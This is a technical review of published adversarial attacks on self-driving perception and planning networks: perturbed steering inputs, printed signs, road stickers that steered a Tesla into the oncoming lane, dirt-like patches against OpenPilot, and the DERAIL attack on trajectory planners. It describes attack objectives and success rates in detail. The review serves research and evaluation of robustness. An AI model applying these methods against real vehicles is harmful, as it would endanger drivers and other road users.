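In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied image attacks used on classifiers to policies that choose actions from images. The policies played four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They had learned through three reinforcement learning algorithms, which use the game's score instead of recordings of experts. Each network chose an action from the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

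The team altered the network's input with the fast gradient sign method. That method needs a correct label to push the output away from, and game frames have none, so the researchers treated the policy's preferred action as correct. They also compared distance measures at matched budgets. The input has 28,224 pixel values, so at ε = 0.001 the L∞ attack could change every value by 0.001. The L1 attack could make the same total change, about 28, by turning a few dozen pixels black or white.

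In many cases, the L∞ attack at ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored with 256 grey levels, so a real attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software. At the same ε, the L1 attack lowered the score most. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than those trained with the other algorithms. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also lowered the score, but by less, and the effect was weaker still when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

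Because the game carried on after each altered frame, these were closed-loop results. Several of the steering studies that followed were open-loop.

### Attacks on recorded drives

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked neural networks trained on 33,608 camera images that Udacity, an online education company, released for a public steering challenge. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to the neural networks, had taken over one of the car's electronic control units, and could send false camera messages over the car's internal network.

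They first turned steering into a classification problem by dividing the angles into left, straight and right at ±0.15. The dataset scales angles by 1/25, so this threshold corresponds to 3.75°. About 70% of the images were "straight". One network, called Epoch after an entry in the challenge, classified 90% of images correctly, and an adaptation of NVIDIA's steering network classified 86% correctly.

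For an image x and a target class t, the attack looks for the perturbation σ that minimises

‖σ‖₂ + c · max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t)

The second term is the amount by which the target class t scores below the highest-scoring other class, and it becomes zero once t scores highest. The constant c sets the weight of this term relative to the size of the change. This is the objective that attacks and counterfactuals share, with class t as the desired output.

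The team took 300 images and tried to shift each one into both of the other classes. On the Epoch network, an L2 distance of 0.82 was enough for every attempt to succeed. For images of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, that is a typical change of about 0.0037 per value, or roughly one grey level out of 255. The NVIDIA network needed a distance of 121.01, which the researchers attribute to its greater complexity. That figure seems doubtful, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, as the paper specifies, it would mean a typical change of more than half the full range, yet the published images look like slightly darker copies of the originals. If the distance was measured on a scale of 0 to 255, the NVIDIA network was no harder to fool than the Epoch network.

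The second attack left the steering angle as a number. With y as the driver's angle and f as the network, it minimises

‖σ‖₂ − c · (f(x + σ) − y)²

This formula does not specify when the search should stop. A larger c produces more error but also a larger perturbation, and the team chose c = 100 as an acceptable compromise. On 100 images, the median squared error rose by a factor of 2.4, and the largest increase was a factor of 69.

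The largest squared error on any attacked image was only 0.014, which corresponds to about 3° of steering. The 69-fold increase in squared error must therefore have started from an error of about a third of a degree or less. The paper gives the network's ordinary mean squared error as 0.03. If both figures use the same scale, even the worst attacked image had a smaller squared error than the network's average.

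### One perturbation for every image

Computing those perturbations for the classifiers took 5 to 25 seconds per image, far too slow to attack a moving car. *Adversarial Driving* (2021), by Wu, Yunas and colleagues, describes two attacks that run in real time on an ordinary processor. The image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for each frame from the gradient of the steering output. The image-agnostic attack, usually called universal, adds the same precomputed perturbation to every frame.

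The target was an NVIDIA-style network in a driving simulator, with outputs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), the Udacity simulator limits steering to 25° either way, so the outputs can be converted to degrees. The averages below cover 800 attacks at ε = 1, which probably means one grey level per pixel value, since the strengths tested ran up to 8.

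| Perturbation at ε = 1 | Mean change in output | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | 0.478 | 12.0 |
| Universal | 0.111 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Random noise of the same strength as an adversarial perturbation barely changes the steering angle, much as Szegedy and colleagues saw with handwritten digits. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported a similar gap for game-playing policies, where crafted perturbations were about ten times as effective as noise.

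The mean effect of the universal perturbation rose from 0.037 at ε = 0.1 to 0.129 at ε = 2, then stayed about level up to ε = 8. The effect of random noise kept growing, to 0.028. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger pattern pushes the output up on some images and down on others. A shift in either direction counts as success under their measure, the mean absolute deviation.

In the simulator, the image-specific attack drove the car out of its lane within a few seconds. The universal attack was milder, but it made the car difficult to control at sharp corners, where a push to the left can keep it from turning right far enough. Even a bias of 2.8° matters because it acts on every frame, and Codevilla and colleagues found that steady errors to one side were the most dangerous kind.

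"Universal" does not always mean the same thing. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, use it for a perturbation that works on most frames of one short video. They attack steering and speed together in 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames, and test each perturbation on the frames used to make it. For steering, they look for a perturbation τ that minimises

Σₙ exp(−d · [f(xₙ + τ) − f(xₙ)] / β)

where the sum runs over the frames xₙ, d is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, and β controls how sharply the penalty falls. Frames whose output has already moved far in the chosen direction contribute almost nothing, so the search concentrates on the ones that still resist. Success on these clips doesn't show that the pattern would work on another road.

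### What counts as success when the output is a number

Almost any perturbation changes a steering angle slightly, so a change in output isn't enough to define a successful attack, as a changed label is for a classifier. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that no formal definition of an adversarial attack exists for models with numerical outputs. Researchers have mostly required an attack to do one of three things: change the output by a minimum amount, shift it in a chosen direction, or increase the squared error.

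Whether an attack succeeds depends on the criterion, as an example from Chernikova's team shows. A perturbation moved the steering output from −4.25° to −2.25°, making a slight left turn slighter. The team puts the boundary between "left" and "straight" at 3.75°, so it counts this as a success. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) would count it as a failure, because it requires a change of more than 0.3 on the scaled output, or 7.5° if 1 stands for 25°. The change slightly helps an attacker who wants the car to go right and hinders one who wants it to go left. Chernikova's paper reports that the squared error rose from 0.0016 to 0.05, about thirtyfold. That can't be right, because on the same scale a 2° change from that starting error gives at most 0.0144, though this is still a ninefold rise.

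Deng and colleagues chose 0.3 as the threshold for a successful attack because, when they drew the paths that different steering deviations would produce, the car clearly turned the wrong way at 0.3. They tested five attacks on three networks trained on the Udacity images, and four of the five succeeded more than 90% of the time on every network. On one of their example images, the five attacks moved the output by 0.07, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.72, so four count as successes at a threshold of 0.3 but only two would at 0.5.

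The threshold can also change which attack looks better. Zhang and colleagues scored several attacks on the CILRS network at four thresholds. The table gives the percentage of frames on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | 3.5° | 14° | 21° | 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 96.3 | 89.5 | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| Perturbation Attack (image-specific) | 86.2 | 54.6 | 24.3 | 15.1 |
| DeepBillboard (universal) | 83.3 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
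| Fast gradient sign method | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an attack counts as successful when it shifts the steering by more than 3.5°, Perturbation Attack succeeds slightly more often than DeepBillboard, but with a threshold of 28°, DeepBillboard succeeds more than twice as often. A success rate at a single threshold doesn't show this difference, and neither does a mean shift. On a different network, UniAda shifted the steering by 3.54° on average, but by more than 3.5° in only a third of frames, because much larger shifts in a minority of frames raised the average.

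An error measure can also ignore the direction of the steering change. Zhang and colleagues keep the sign when they compute the error, so a push the wrong way counts against the attack. They tried to steer a network to the right on seven real-world videos, and DeepBillboard moved it left on average in three of them. An absolute measure would have counted those shifts as successes. The choice of measure depends partly on whether it should reflect the attacker's goal or the harm to the victim. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) points out that an attack can miss the attacker's target and still harm the victim. Similarly, a car that swerves left when the attacker wanted it to go right is still in danger.

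All these criteria compare numbers without checking whether the correct steering has changed. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) requires an attack to change the network's steering by at least a chosen angle θ while a person would still steer the same way in both images. An invisible perturbation automatically meets the second condition, but the fog studied in the paper has to be checked, since thick fog might be a good reason to drive differently.

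An explanation has to specify the desired output, which Ha and Bender (2025) call the reference value in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*. Once the distance measure is fixed, "What would have made the network steer straight ahead instead of 4° left?" has a definite answer, unlike "What would have increased its error?" *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that read brain signals, defines an attack with a specified target. The attack finds the smallest L2 change that raises the output to at least t above the true value. Replacing the true value with the model's original output gives a counterfactual for a shift of t.

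### What the perturbations reveal about the network

The clearest perturbation in these studies comes from Pong. Under an L1 budget, the attack on a DQN policy added a second ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Anyone who knows the game can read this as evidence that the policy responds to something ball-shaped at that position. The L∞ attack also made the policy miss, but through a change that nobody could see or interpret. The brake-light example showed the same contrast between L1 and L∞ attacks.

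Results from steering networks have been harder to interpret. When Deng and colleagues amplified their perturbations fivefold, those from AdvGAN, an attack that uses a generative network, resembled the yellow and white lane lines. They conclude that the attack had learned that lane lines influence the steering angle. This is plausible, but AdvGAN also trains its generator to make the altered images look like real road images, which could favour lane-like streaks even if the steering network doesn't use lane lines.

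Their transfer results also cast doubt on the lane-line explanation. All three networks learned from the same recordings, so a perturbation that exploited a shared reliance on lane lines should have affected the other networks too. Perturbations from the two AdvGAN attacks succeeded on a different network in at most 8.4% of cases, and usually in far fewer. Smaller shifts in the same direction may have fallen below the 0.3 threshold, so the lane-line explanation could still be right. But the low transfer rates suggest that much of each attack's strength depended on the particular weights of one network. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports similarly poor transfer between newer planners with different architectures.

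Even a perturbation that people cannot interpret gives an engineer an upper limit on how much change the network can tolerate. Comparing it with random noise shows how unusual the damaging direction is, and a universal perturbation shows that the weakness does not depend on the details of one scene. None of this identifies what determines the steering in normal driving, when no such pattern is present.

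In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) used the network's internal activations to mark the regions that seemed to matter, such as lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars and grass at the roadside. They then shifted only those regions sideways in 200 images. The steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background changed it much less. The marked regions included a margin of 30 pixels, so the test can't separate the effect of a lane line from that of the road surface beside it.

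An engineer could check a perturbation in a similar way by adding only the part that falls on the lane lines, then only the rest, and comparing how much each changes the steering angle.

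## Attacks with paint, patches and signs on real roads and production cars

The attacks on steering networks changed pixel values inside the software. An attacker without access to the software has to change the scene in front of the camera, for example with a sticker on a sign or paint on the road. The attacker then controls only one object in the image and has little control over how it appears to the camera. The object grows in the image as the car approaches, the viewing angle and light change, and both the printer and the camera distort the colours. The pattern also has to work in many consecutive frames, because a detector that misses a stop sign in one frame may find it in the next.

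### Printed signs at different distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that these conditions defeat most attacks. They used three standard methods to alter photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss them. For the fast gradient sign method, they let every pixel change by up to 51 of 255 grey levels, a very high limit. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-sized sign several metres away.

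YOLO detected the unaltered prints in 65% of photographs at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. For prints altered by an iterative attack, the rates were 29% and 27%. The attack had almost no effect at 1.5 metres, where the camera no longer resolved the fine pattern. Attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier produced coarser patterns, however, and one of these worked better from further away. It reduced correct recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern tends to work best at one distance, and that a moving car is at that distance only briefly.

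They also attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln MKZ. YOLO processed images from a windscreen camera but did not control the car. It rarely missed the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would be enough to keep the car safe.

The drive was a weak test because the camera never came close enough to the prints to resolve the perturbation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack also needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. More importantly, none of the three methods accounted for changes in viewpoint. The paper ends with the question of whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

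### Averaging over random transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. An ordinary attack raises the probability of the target class for one image. Theirs raises the average over many random versions of that image, a method they call expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

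E [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over transformations t drawn from T

T is the range of transformations that the attacker expects, such as rotation, rescaling, dimming and camera noise, and t is one of them drawn at random. P is the classifier's probability for the target class. The distance d, weighted by λ, compares the altered and original images after the same transformation, so it measures the change that a viewer would see. Apart from the average, attacks and counterfactual explanations share this objective.

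At each step, the search draws a new sample of transformations, computes the gradient for each and moves the pixels in the average direction. Changes that help the attack from most angles therefore accumulate, while those that help from one angle and hurt from others largely cancel out.

The classifier gave altered versions of 1,000 photographs the target label under 96.4% of random transformations. For solid objects, the team treated rendering a three-dimensional shape as another transformation, then printed two of the results. The classifier labelled a printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10.

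The wider the range of transformations an attack must withstand, the larger the perturbation generally has to be. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found the same with object detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, five months after their sceptical paper. They could now make physical objects that fooled a detector, but only with large changes. Attacks that work in the physical world therefore tend to be visible.

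### Painted lines in a simulator

An attack that fools a classifier from many angles won't necessarily make a car crash. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) studied how attacks affect driving, entirely in the CARLA simulator. They painted black lines on the simulated road, which a person might take for skid marks and ignore. Their main target was an imitation-learned policy that takes a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the intersection", and outputs steering, throttle and brake.

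Scoring each pattern required a closed-loop simulation of 20 to 40 seconds. The team had no gradient to follow, so it used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern. The team tried 400 random patterns and then 600 chosen this way.

The search worked much better when it scored each pattern by adding up the absolute differences from the steering in an unattacked drive, rather than by adding up the steering angles themselves. The sum of the angles should be large if the lines push the car to one side. But when the policy swerved and then recovered, its left and right steering cancelled out, so a dangerous swerve could score the same as a normal drive. On a straight road, 99% of the patterns chosen with this sum left the car safely in its lane. The table gives the percentage of the 600 patterns chosen using absolute differences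 that caused each kind of infraction.

| Scenario | Entered opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| Left turn | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight road | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The search had already identified harmful patterns, so these percentages do not measure how often an ordinary skid mark would cause a crash. Right turns were the most dangerous in these tests.

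The team also tried to make the car take a different route without committing an infraction. For example, they recorded the policy's steering under the command to turn right, then gave it the command to go straight and searched for lines that reproduced the recorded steering. The attack worked for 25.9% of patterns when the car should have turned right and the attacker wanted it to go straight, and for none when it should have gone straight and the attacker wanted it to turn left.

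### Stickers in front of a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line. When they fed altered images directly to the car's network, strong noise on the line erased it, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches on the ground around a real line also removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest version that worked seemed so conspicuous that a driver would notice it. The researchers judged the lane detection to be robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

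The researchers then tested whether the network, which recognised incomplete lane lines well, would also accept a fake one. When they added three small squares to an image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then stuck a few small stickers on the road in an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The report doesn't give the number of runs, so it shows that the attack can work on a production car but not how reliably.

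In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also said the report did not qualify for its bug bounty programme, but praised the effort and skill behind it.

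### Road patches and the driver's reaction time

Tesla's argument fails if the car leaves its lane before the driver can react. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, made this their criterion for a successful attack. They used an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds and required the car to move sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within that time.

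The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. One network detects the lane lines and a conventional controller steers along the middle of the lane, so the system is not an end-to-end policy. The controller can change the steering by only 0.25° every hundredth of a second. At 45 miles per hour, a patch that fooled a single frame would therefore move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

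A patch has to fool the lane detector over a series of frames, and what each frame shows depends on how the car responded to the earlier ones. Random transformations ignore this dependence, so Sato's team used a simple model of the car's motion to predict its path under attack, then shifted and rotated recorded road images to match. They optimised the patch on the resulting sequence, using a score that rewarded bending the detected lane to one side. The patches were grey, looked like dirt and left the real lane markings intact.

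The team tested patches 24 to 36 metres long on 40 ten-second clips of recorded driving, trying to steer the car both left and right in each clip. The patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average. The team compared their method with two others over the same area. One optimised a dirty patch over random transformations of a single frame, and the other searched for the most damaging straight white line. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

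| Length of patch area | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised with motion model | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 100 |
| Patch optimised over random transformations | 0 | 8.8 | 21.3 | 50.0 |
| Drawn white line | 2.5 | 13.8 | 31.3 | 53.8 |

All of these figures come from patches added digitally to recorded images. To test whether the attack would still work with a printed patch and under different lighting, the researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and filmed it with OpenPilot's camera. The printed patch changed the steering command from 0.9° right to 24.5° left, close to the intended 23.4°. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

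The researchers never laid a patch on a real road. They tested a real Toyota Camry by inserting the false lane detections into the software and placing cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same faulty lane detection. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. The test shows that the car's other safety features could not make up for false lane detections, but it does not show that a patch on asphalt would cause them.

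OpenPilot was the only production system that Sato and colleagues could test, so lane detection in other production cars may respond differently. Even among versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, patches made for one version fooled the others only 63% of the time on average.

### Altered traffic signs and production cars

Researchers have tested attacks on traffic signs more often on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

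The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. They had only black-box access to the cars, so they computed the patterns on two publicly available detectors. They mounted the altered signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. The team tried each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car three times.

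The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. The rates in those papers also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% succeeded on one.

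The attacks probably failed in part because most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers put a sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, which is much harder than defeating the majority vote that Lu's team proposed.

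If a car has m opportunities to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability x, the attack hides the sign only if it succeeds every time, which has probability xᵐ. Making the car detect a fake sign takes only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to printed signs they had tested on publicly available detectors, with full access to each detector. The success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. A fake-sign attack from the same paper as the strongest hiding attack reached 88%. The calculation treats each opportunity as independent, but a pattern that works at one distance may well be more likely to work at the next. If so, the formula makes hiding a sign look harder than it is.

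Memory can't fully explain these results, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that the attacks fooled did remember signs. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too, but the manufacturers keep those details secret. The road tests covered only hidden signs, not fake ones, which memory should make more dangerous. The researchers told all four manufacturers about their results and agreed not to name the models they had tested.

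Drivers and other parts of a driving system can also weaken an attack. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder, though carefully designed ones still work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on a complete driving system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises earlier attack studies for largely ignoring driver reactions, emergency braking and lane warnings. The Camry test is a partial exception, but the car's own safeguards did not help in that test.

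Much of the recent work uses model cars or simulators instead of production cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car and fooled detectors 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in simulation. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches on a screen behind a leading vehicle, in CARLA and on a small robot car indoors. *Off the Rails* tested simulated patches on trajectory planners, and *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested them on a vision-language model.

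### Visible changes as explanations

Painted lines are easy to describe, so if two dark lines on a right-hand bend make a policy steer left, an engineer has a clue to what the policy follows. Boloor and colleagues looked for the reason the lines had this effect by tracing the 200 strongest activations in one layer of the network back to the pixels that caused them.

On the unaltered right turn, the policy steered right (+0.58), and the traced pixels followed the double yellow line. With the black lines added, it steered left (−0.18), and the traced pixels lay mainly on those lines. On an ordinary left turn, it also steered left (−0.24), and the traced pixels followed the kerb. The researchers suspect that the policy treated the black lines as a kerb and steered away from them.

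This is a plausible reading of three single images, but the strongest activations in a layer are not necessarily the ones that determine the steering. The search provides some separate evidence. Successful pairs of lines had rotation angles between 90° and 115°, so dark paint on the road was not enough by itself. This narrow range fits the kerb explanation, but it would also fit a response to any edge at those angles.

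An engineer could turn the painted lines into a counterfactual explanation by shortening or fading them until any further reduction would let the car keep to its route. Tencent's stickers are already closer to such an explanation because they show how little the Tesla needed to detect a lane, and that it would follow a detected lane even into oncoming traffic.

Sato's patches are visible too, but nobody can tell by looking at one which part of the dirt bends the detected lane. The white lines in the same study are easy to interpret, since one might expect a lane detector to follow a line that looks like a lane marking. Over 12 metres of road, the lines succeeded in 2.5% of cases and the dirt in 66.3%. The dirt had an advantage because its pattern could vary across the whole patch, while a line could vary only in its start and end points. Even so, an engineer who tested only changes that people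 can describe would have missed most of this detector's weakness.

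## Camera attacks on end-to-end trajectory planners

A steering network outputs one number, and an attack shifts that number. Many newer planners instead choose from a list of candidate trajectories, so a small change to the image may have no effect on the car or may switch it to a different manoeuvre.

### Scores and margins

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, describe a planner of this kind called GTRS. It works in four steps:

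1. A neural network turns the camera images into a set of internal features that describe the scene.
2. The planner assembles its candidates. A fixed list, or vocabulary, supplies 8,192 trajectories, and a generative model adds 100 that suit the current scene.
3. Learned scorers rate every candidate using the image features.
4. The planner returns the candidate with the highest score, and a controller steers the car along it.

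Recent planners still use this design. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) relies on scoring alone and builds a very dense vocabulary of trajectories by combining paths with speed profiles. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical trajectories, adjusts them to the scene in two steps and scores the results.

Suppose a car has stopped ahead and a planner has three candidate trajectories. The table shows each trajectory's score for the original image and for two slightly altered versions of it.

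| Candidate | Original image | Altered image A | Altered image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the stopped car | **4.00** | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Move into the empty lane on the left | 3.70 | **3.85** | 3.70 |
| Keep going at the same speed | 3.50 | 3.50 | **3.75** |

The decision margin, the gap between the best and second-best scores, is 0.3 for the original image. With image A, the car changes lanes, which is an acceptable response to the scene, so image A isn't adversarial. With image B, the car drives into the stopped vehicle, although no score has changed by more than 0.3.

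If no perturbation within the budget can change any score by more than s, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2s. The planner will therefore keep braking if s is below 0.15, and the crash cannot score higher than braking if s is below 0.25.

*Off the Rails*, a June 2026 paper on attacking these planners, contains a theorem based on the same reasoning. If a score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the image features, then overturning a margin of m requires a feature change larger than m/(2L). The proof shows only that a change of this size is necessary to switch the trajectory, although the paper presents it as sufficient. Such a change could instead raise the score of the safe candidate. The theorem can therefore show that a planner is safe, but only experiments can show that it is vulnerable.

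Scored candidates also make it easy to ask for a counterfactual explanation, because an engineer can pick one of them as the desired output. Attacks on these planners have so far searched instead for the most dangerous trajectory within a budget, or for the largest disturbance to the features.

### DERAIL

DERAIL, the attack in *Off the Rails*, uses projected gradient descent with full access to the planner's weights. Picking the highest-scoring trajectory gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which one is picked. While searching, the attack therefore replaces the chosen trajectory with an average of all the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The planner still drives the highest-scoring candidate.

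The attack then maximises a weighted sum of three terms. Here xₜ and yₜ are the forward and sideways positions at point t of the averaged trajectory, and Δₜ is the distance from point t to the next.

- Forward aggression is the mean of xₜ minus γ · Σ|yₜ|. It rewards driving far ahead without swerving.
- Boundary push is the mean of |yₜ| plus μ times the largest |yₜ|. It rewards drifting sideways.
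- Sudden braking is λ · Σ(Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)² minus the mean of Δₜ. It rewards slow progress and abrupt changes of speed.

None of the terms refers to the road or to other vehicles, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct trajectory. The terms also partly conflict, since the first rewards speed and the third rewards slowness. Without the braking term, the attack lowered the driving score at least as much on three of the four planners, so that term seems to add little.

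They tested the attack on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls its method non-reactive simulation. The planner receives the sensor data from one real moment and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the planner gets no further images. A scene scores zero if the car leaves the road or causes a crash with another road user. Otherwise, the score mainly reflects progress, comfort and how close the car came to a collision.

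The appendix to *Off the Rails* calls this closed-loop evaluation, but an altered image affects only one decision. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't model long-term interaction or compounding errors. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses NAVSIM alongside HUGSIM, a simulator that is closed-loop. HUGSIM reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions and lets other vehicles react to the car.

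DERAIL altered only the front camera's image, by at most 8 of 255 grey levels per pixel, in 20 steps. The researchers compared it with three attacks under the same limits. One maximised the planner's training loss, another pushed the image features away from their original values, and the third, DP-Attacker, maximised the loss that the planner uses during training with random noise. The table shows the strongest of these three for each planner.

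| Planner | Score before | Score under DERAIL | Drop under DERAIL (%) | Drop under best other attack (%) | Collision rate before and under DERAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.37 | 60.0 | 34.2 | 1.0 → 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 80.1 | 46.0 | 11.3 → 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.22 | 72.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 → 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.50 | 39.8 | 19.1 | 7.9 → 25.8 |

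These are large effects. Two of the attacked planners did about as badly as a car that uses no camera input and holds its speed and heading. On NAVSIM's test scenes, such a car scores 0.22, while human drivers score 0.95. The comparison is rough because the samples and scoring rules differ slightly. The conclusion of *Off the Rails* gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but that figure is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

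DERAIL's advantage over the other attacks came from its objective. The researchers computed the gradient of a separate loss that measured collisions and compared its direction with the direction of each attack. On two recorded drives, the average cosine similarity was 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL but about zero for DP-Attacker. Making a planner's internal predictions worse doesn't necessarily make it choose a dangerous trajectory. Attacking the image features of DiffusionDrive, for example, left its average score unchanged.

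The attack also works with a much smaller budget. In a smaller sample of scenes, GTRS-Aug collided 11.4% of the time without an attack and 30.4% of the time with a budget of only two grey levels. The rate reached 50.6% at eight levels and barely rose with larger budgets.

*Off the Rails* also reports that DERAIL succeeded 100% of the time on every planner, but this figure is much less informative because any drop in score counts as a success. By the same measure, the feature attack on DiffusionDrive succeeded 44% of the time even though the average score rose slightly.

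GTRS-Dense resisted the attacks best. The paper suggests this is because it combines several scorers, including ones for collisions and for staying on the road, but GTRS-Aug has the same kinds of scorer and lost 72.9% of its score. The scorers are neural networks that use the same image features, so a perturbation that hides a vehicle from one may hide it from the others.

The perturbations were nearly invisible, and the paper doesn't identify which parts of a scene they exploited, but a smaller test comparing cameras gives a rough clue. Attacking GTRS-DP through the front camera lowered its score by 73.8%, compared with 19.2% through the left camera and 7.3% through the right. For DiffusionDrive, the drops were much closer, at 57.8%, 51.2% and 50.3%. This suggests that DiffusionDrive is more sensitive than GTRS-DP to attacks on its side cameras. It doesn't show how much either planner uses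 those cameras in normal driving, because an attack may exploit a camera that otherwise has little influence.

### One patch for many frames

The same researchers also pasted a simulated patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch was half as wide and half as high as the vehicle's bounding box. They optimised it over random transformations but didn't print it.

| Planner | Collision rate in one drive, before and with patch (%) | Average collision rate over all tested drives, before and with patch (%) | Average drop in score (%) |
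|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7 → 33.3 | 1.3 → 13.6 | 13.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3 → 25.0 | 9.3 → 10.7 | 2.9 |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7 → 25.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 | 7.4 |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3 → 33.3 | 0.7 → 2.9 | 3.3 |

The results for the single drive are not representative. The collision rate for GTRS-Dense rose by 25 percentage points in that drive but by 2.2 points on average. All the rates for the single drive are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that it contained about 12 usable scenes. If so, DiffusionDrive's collisions rose from two to four, compared with three when the patch had random colours.

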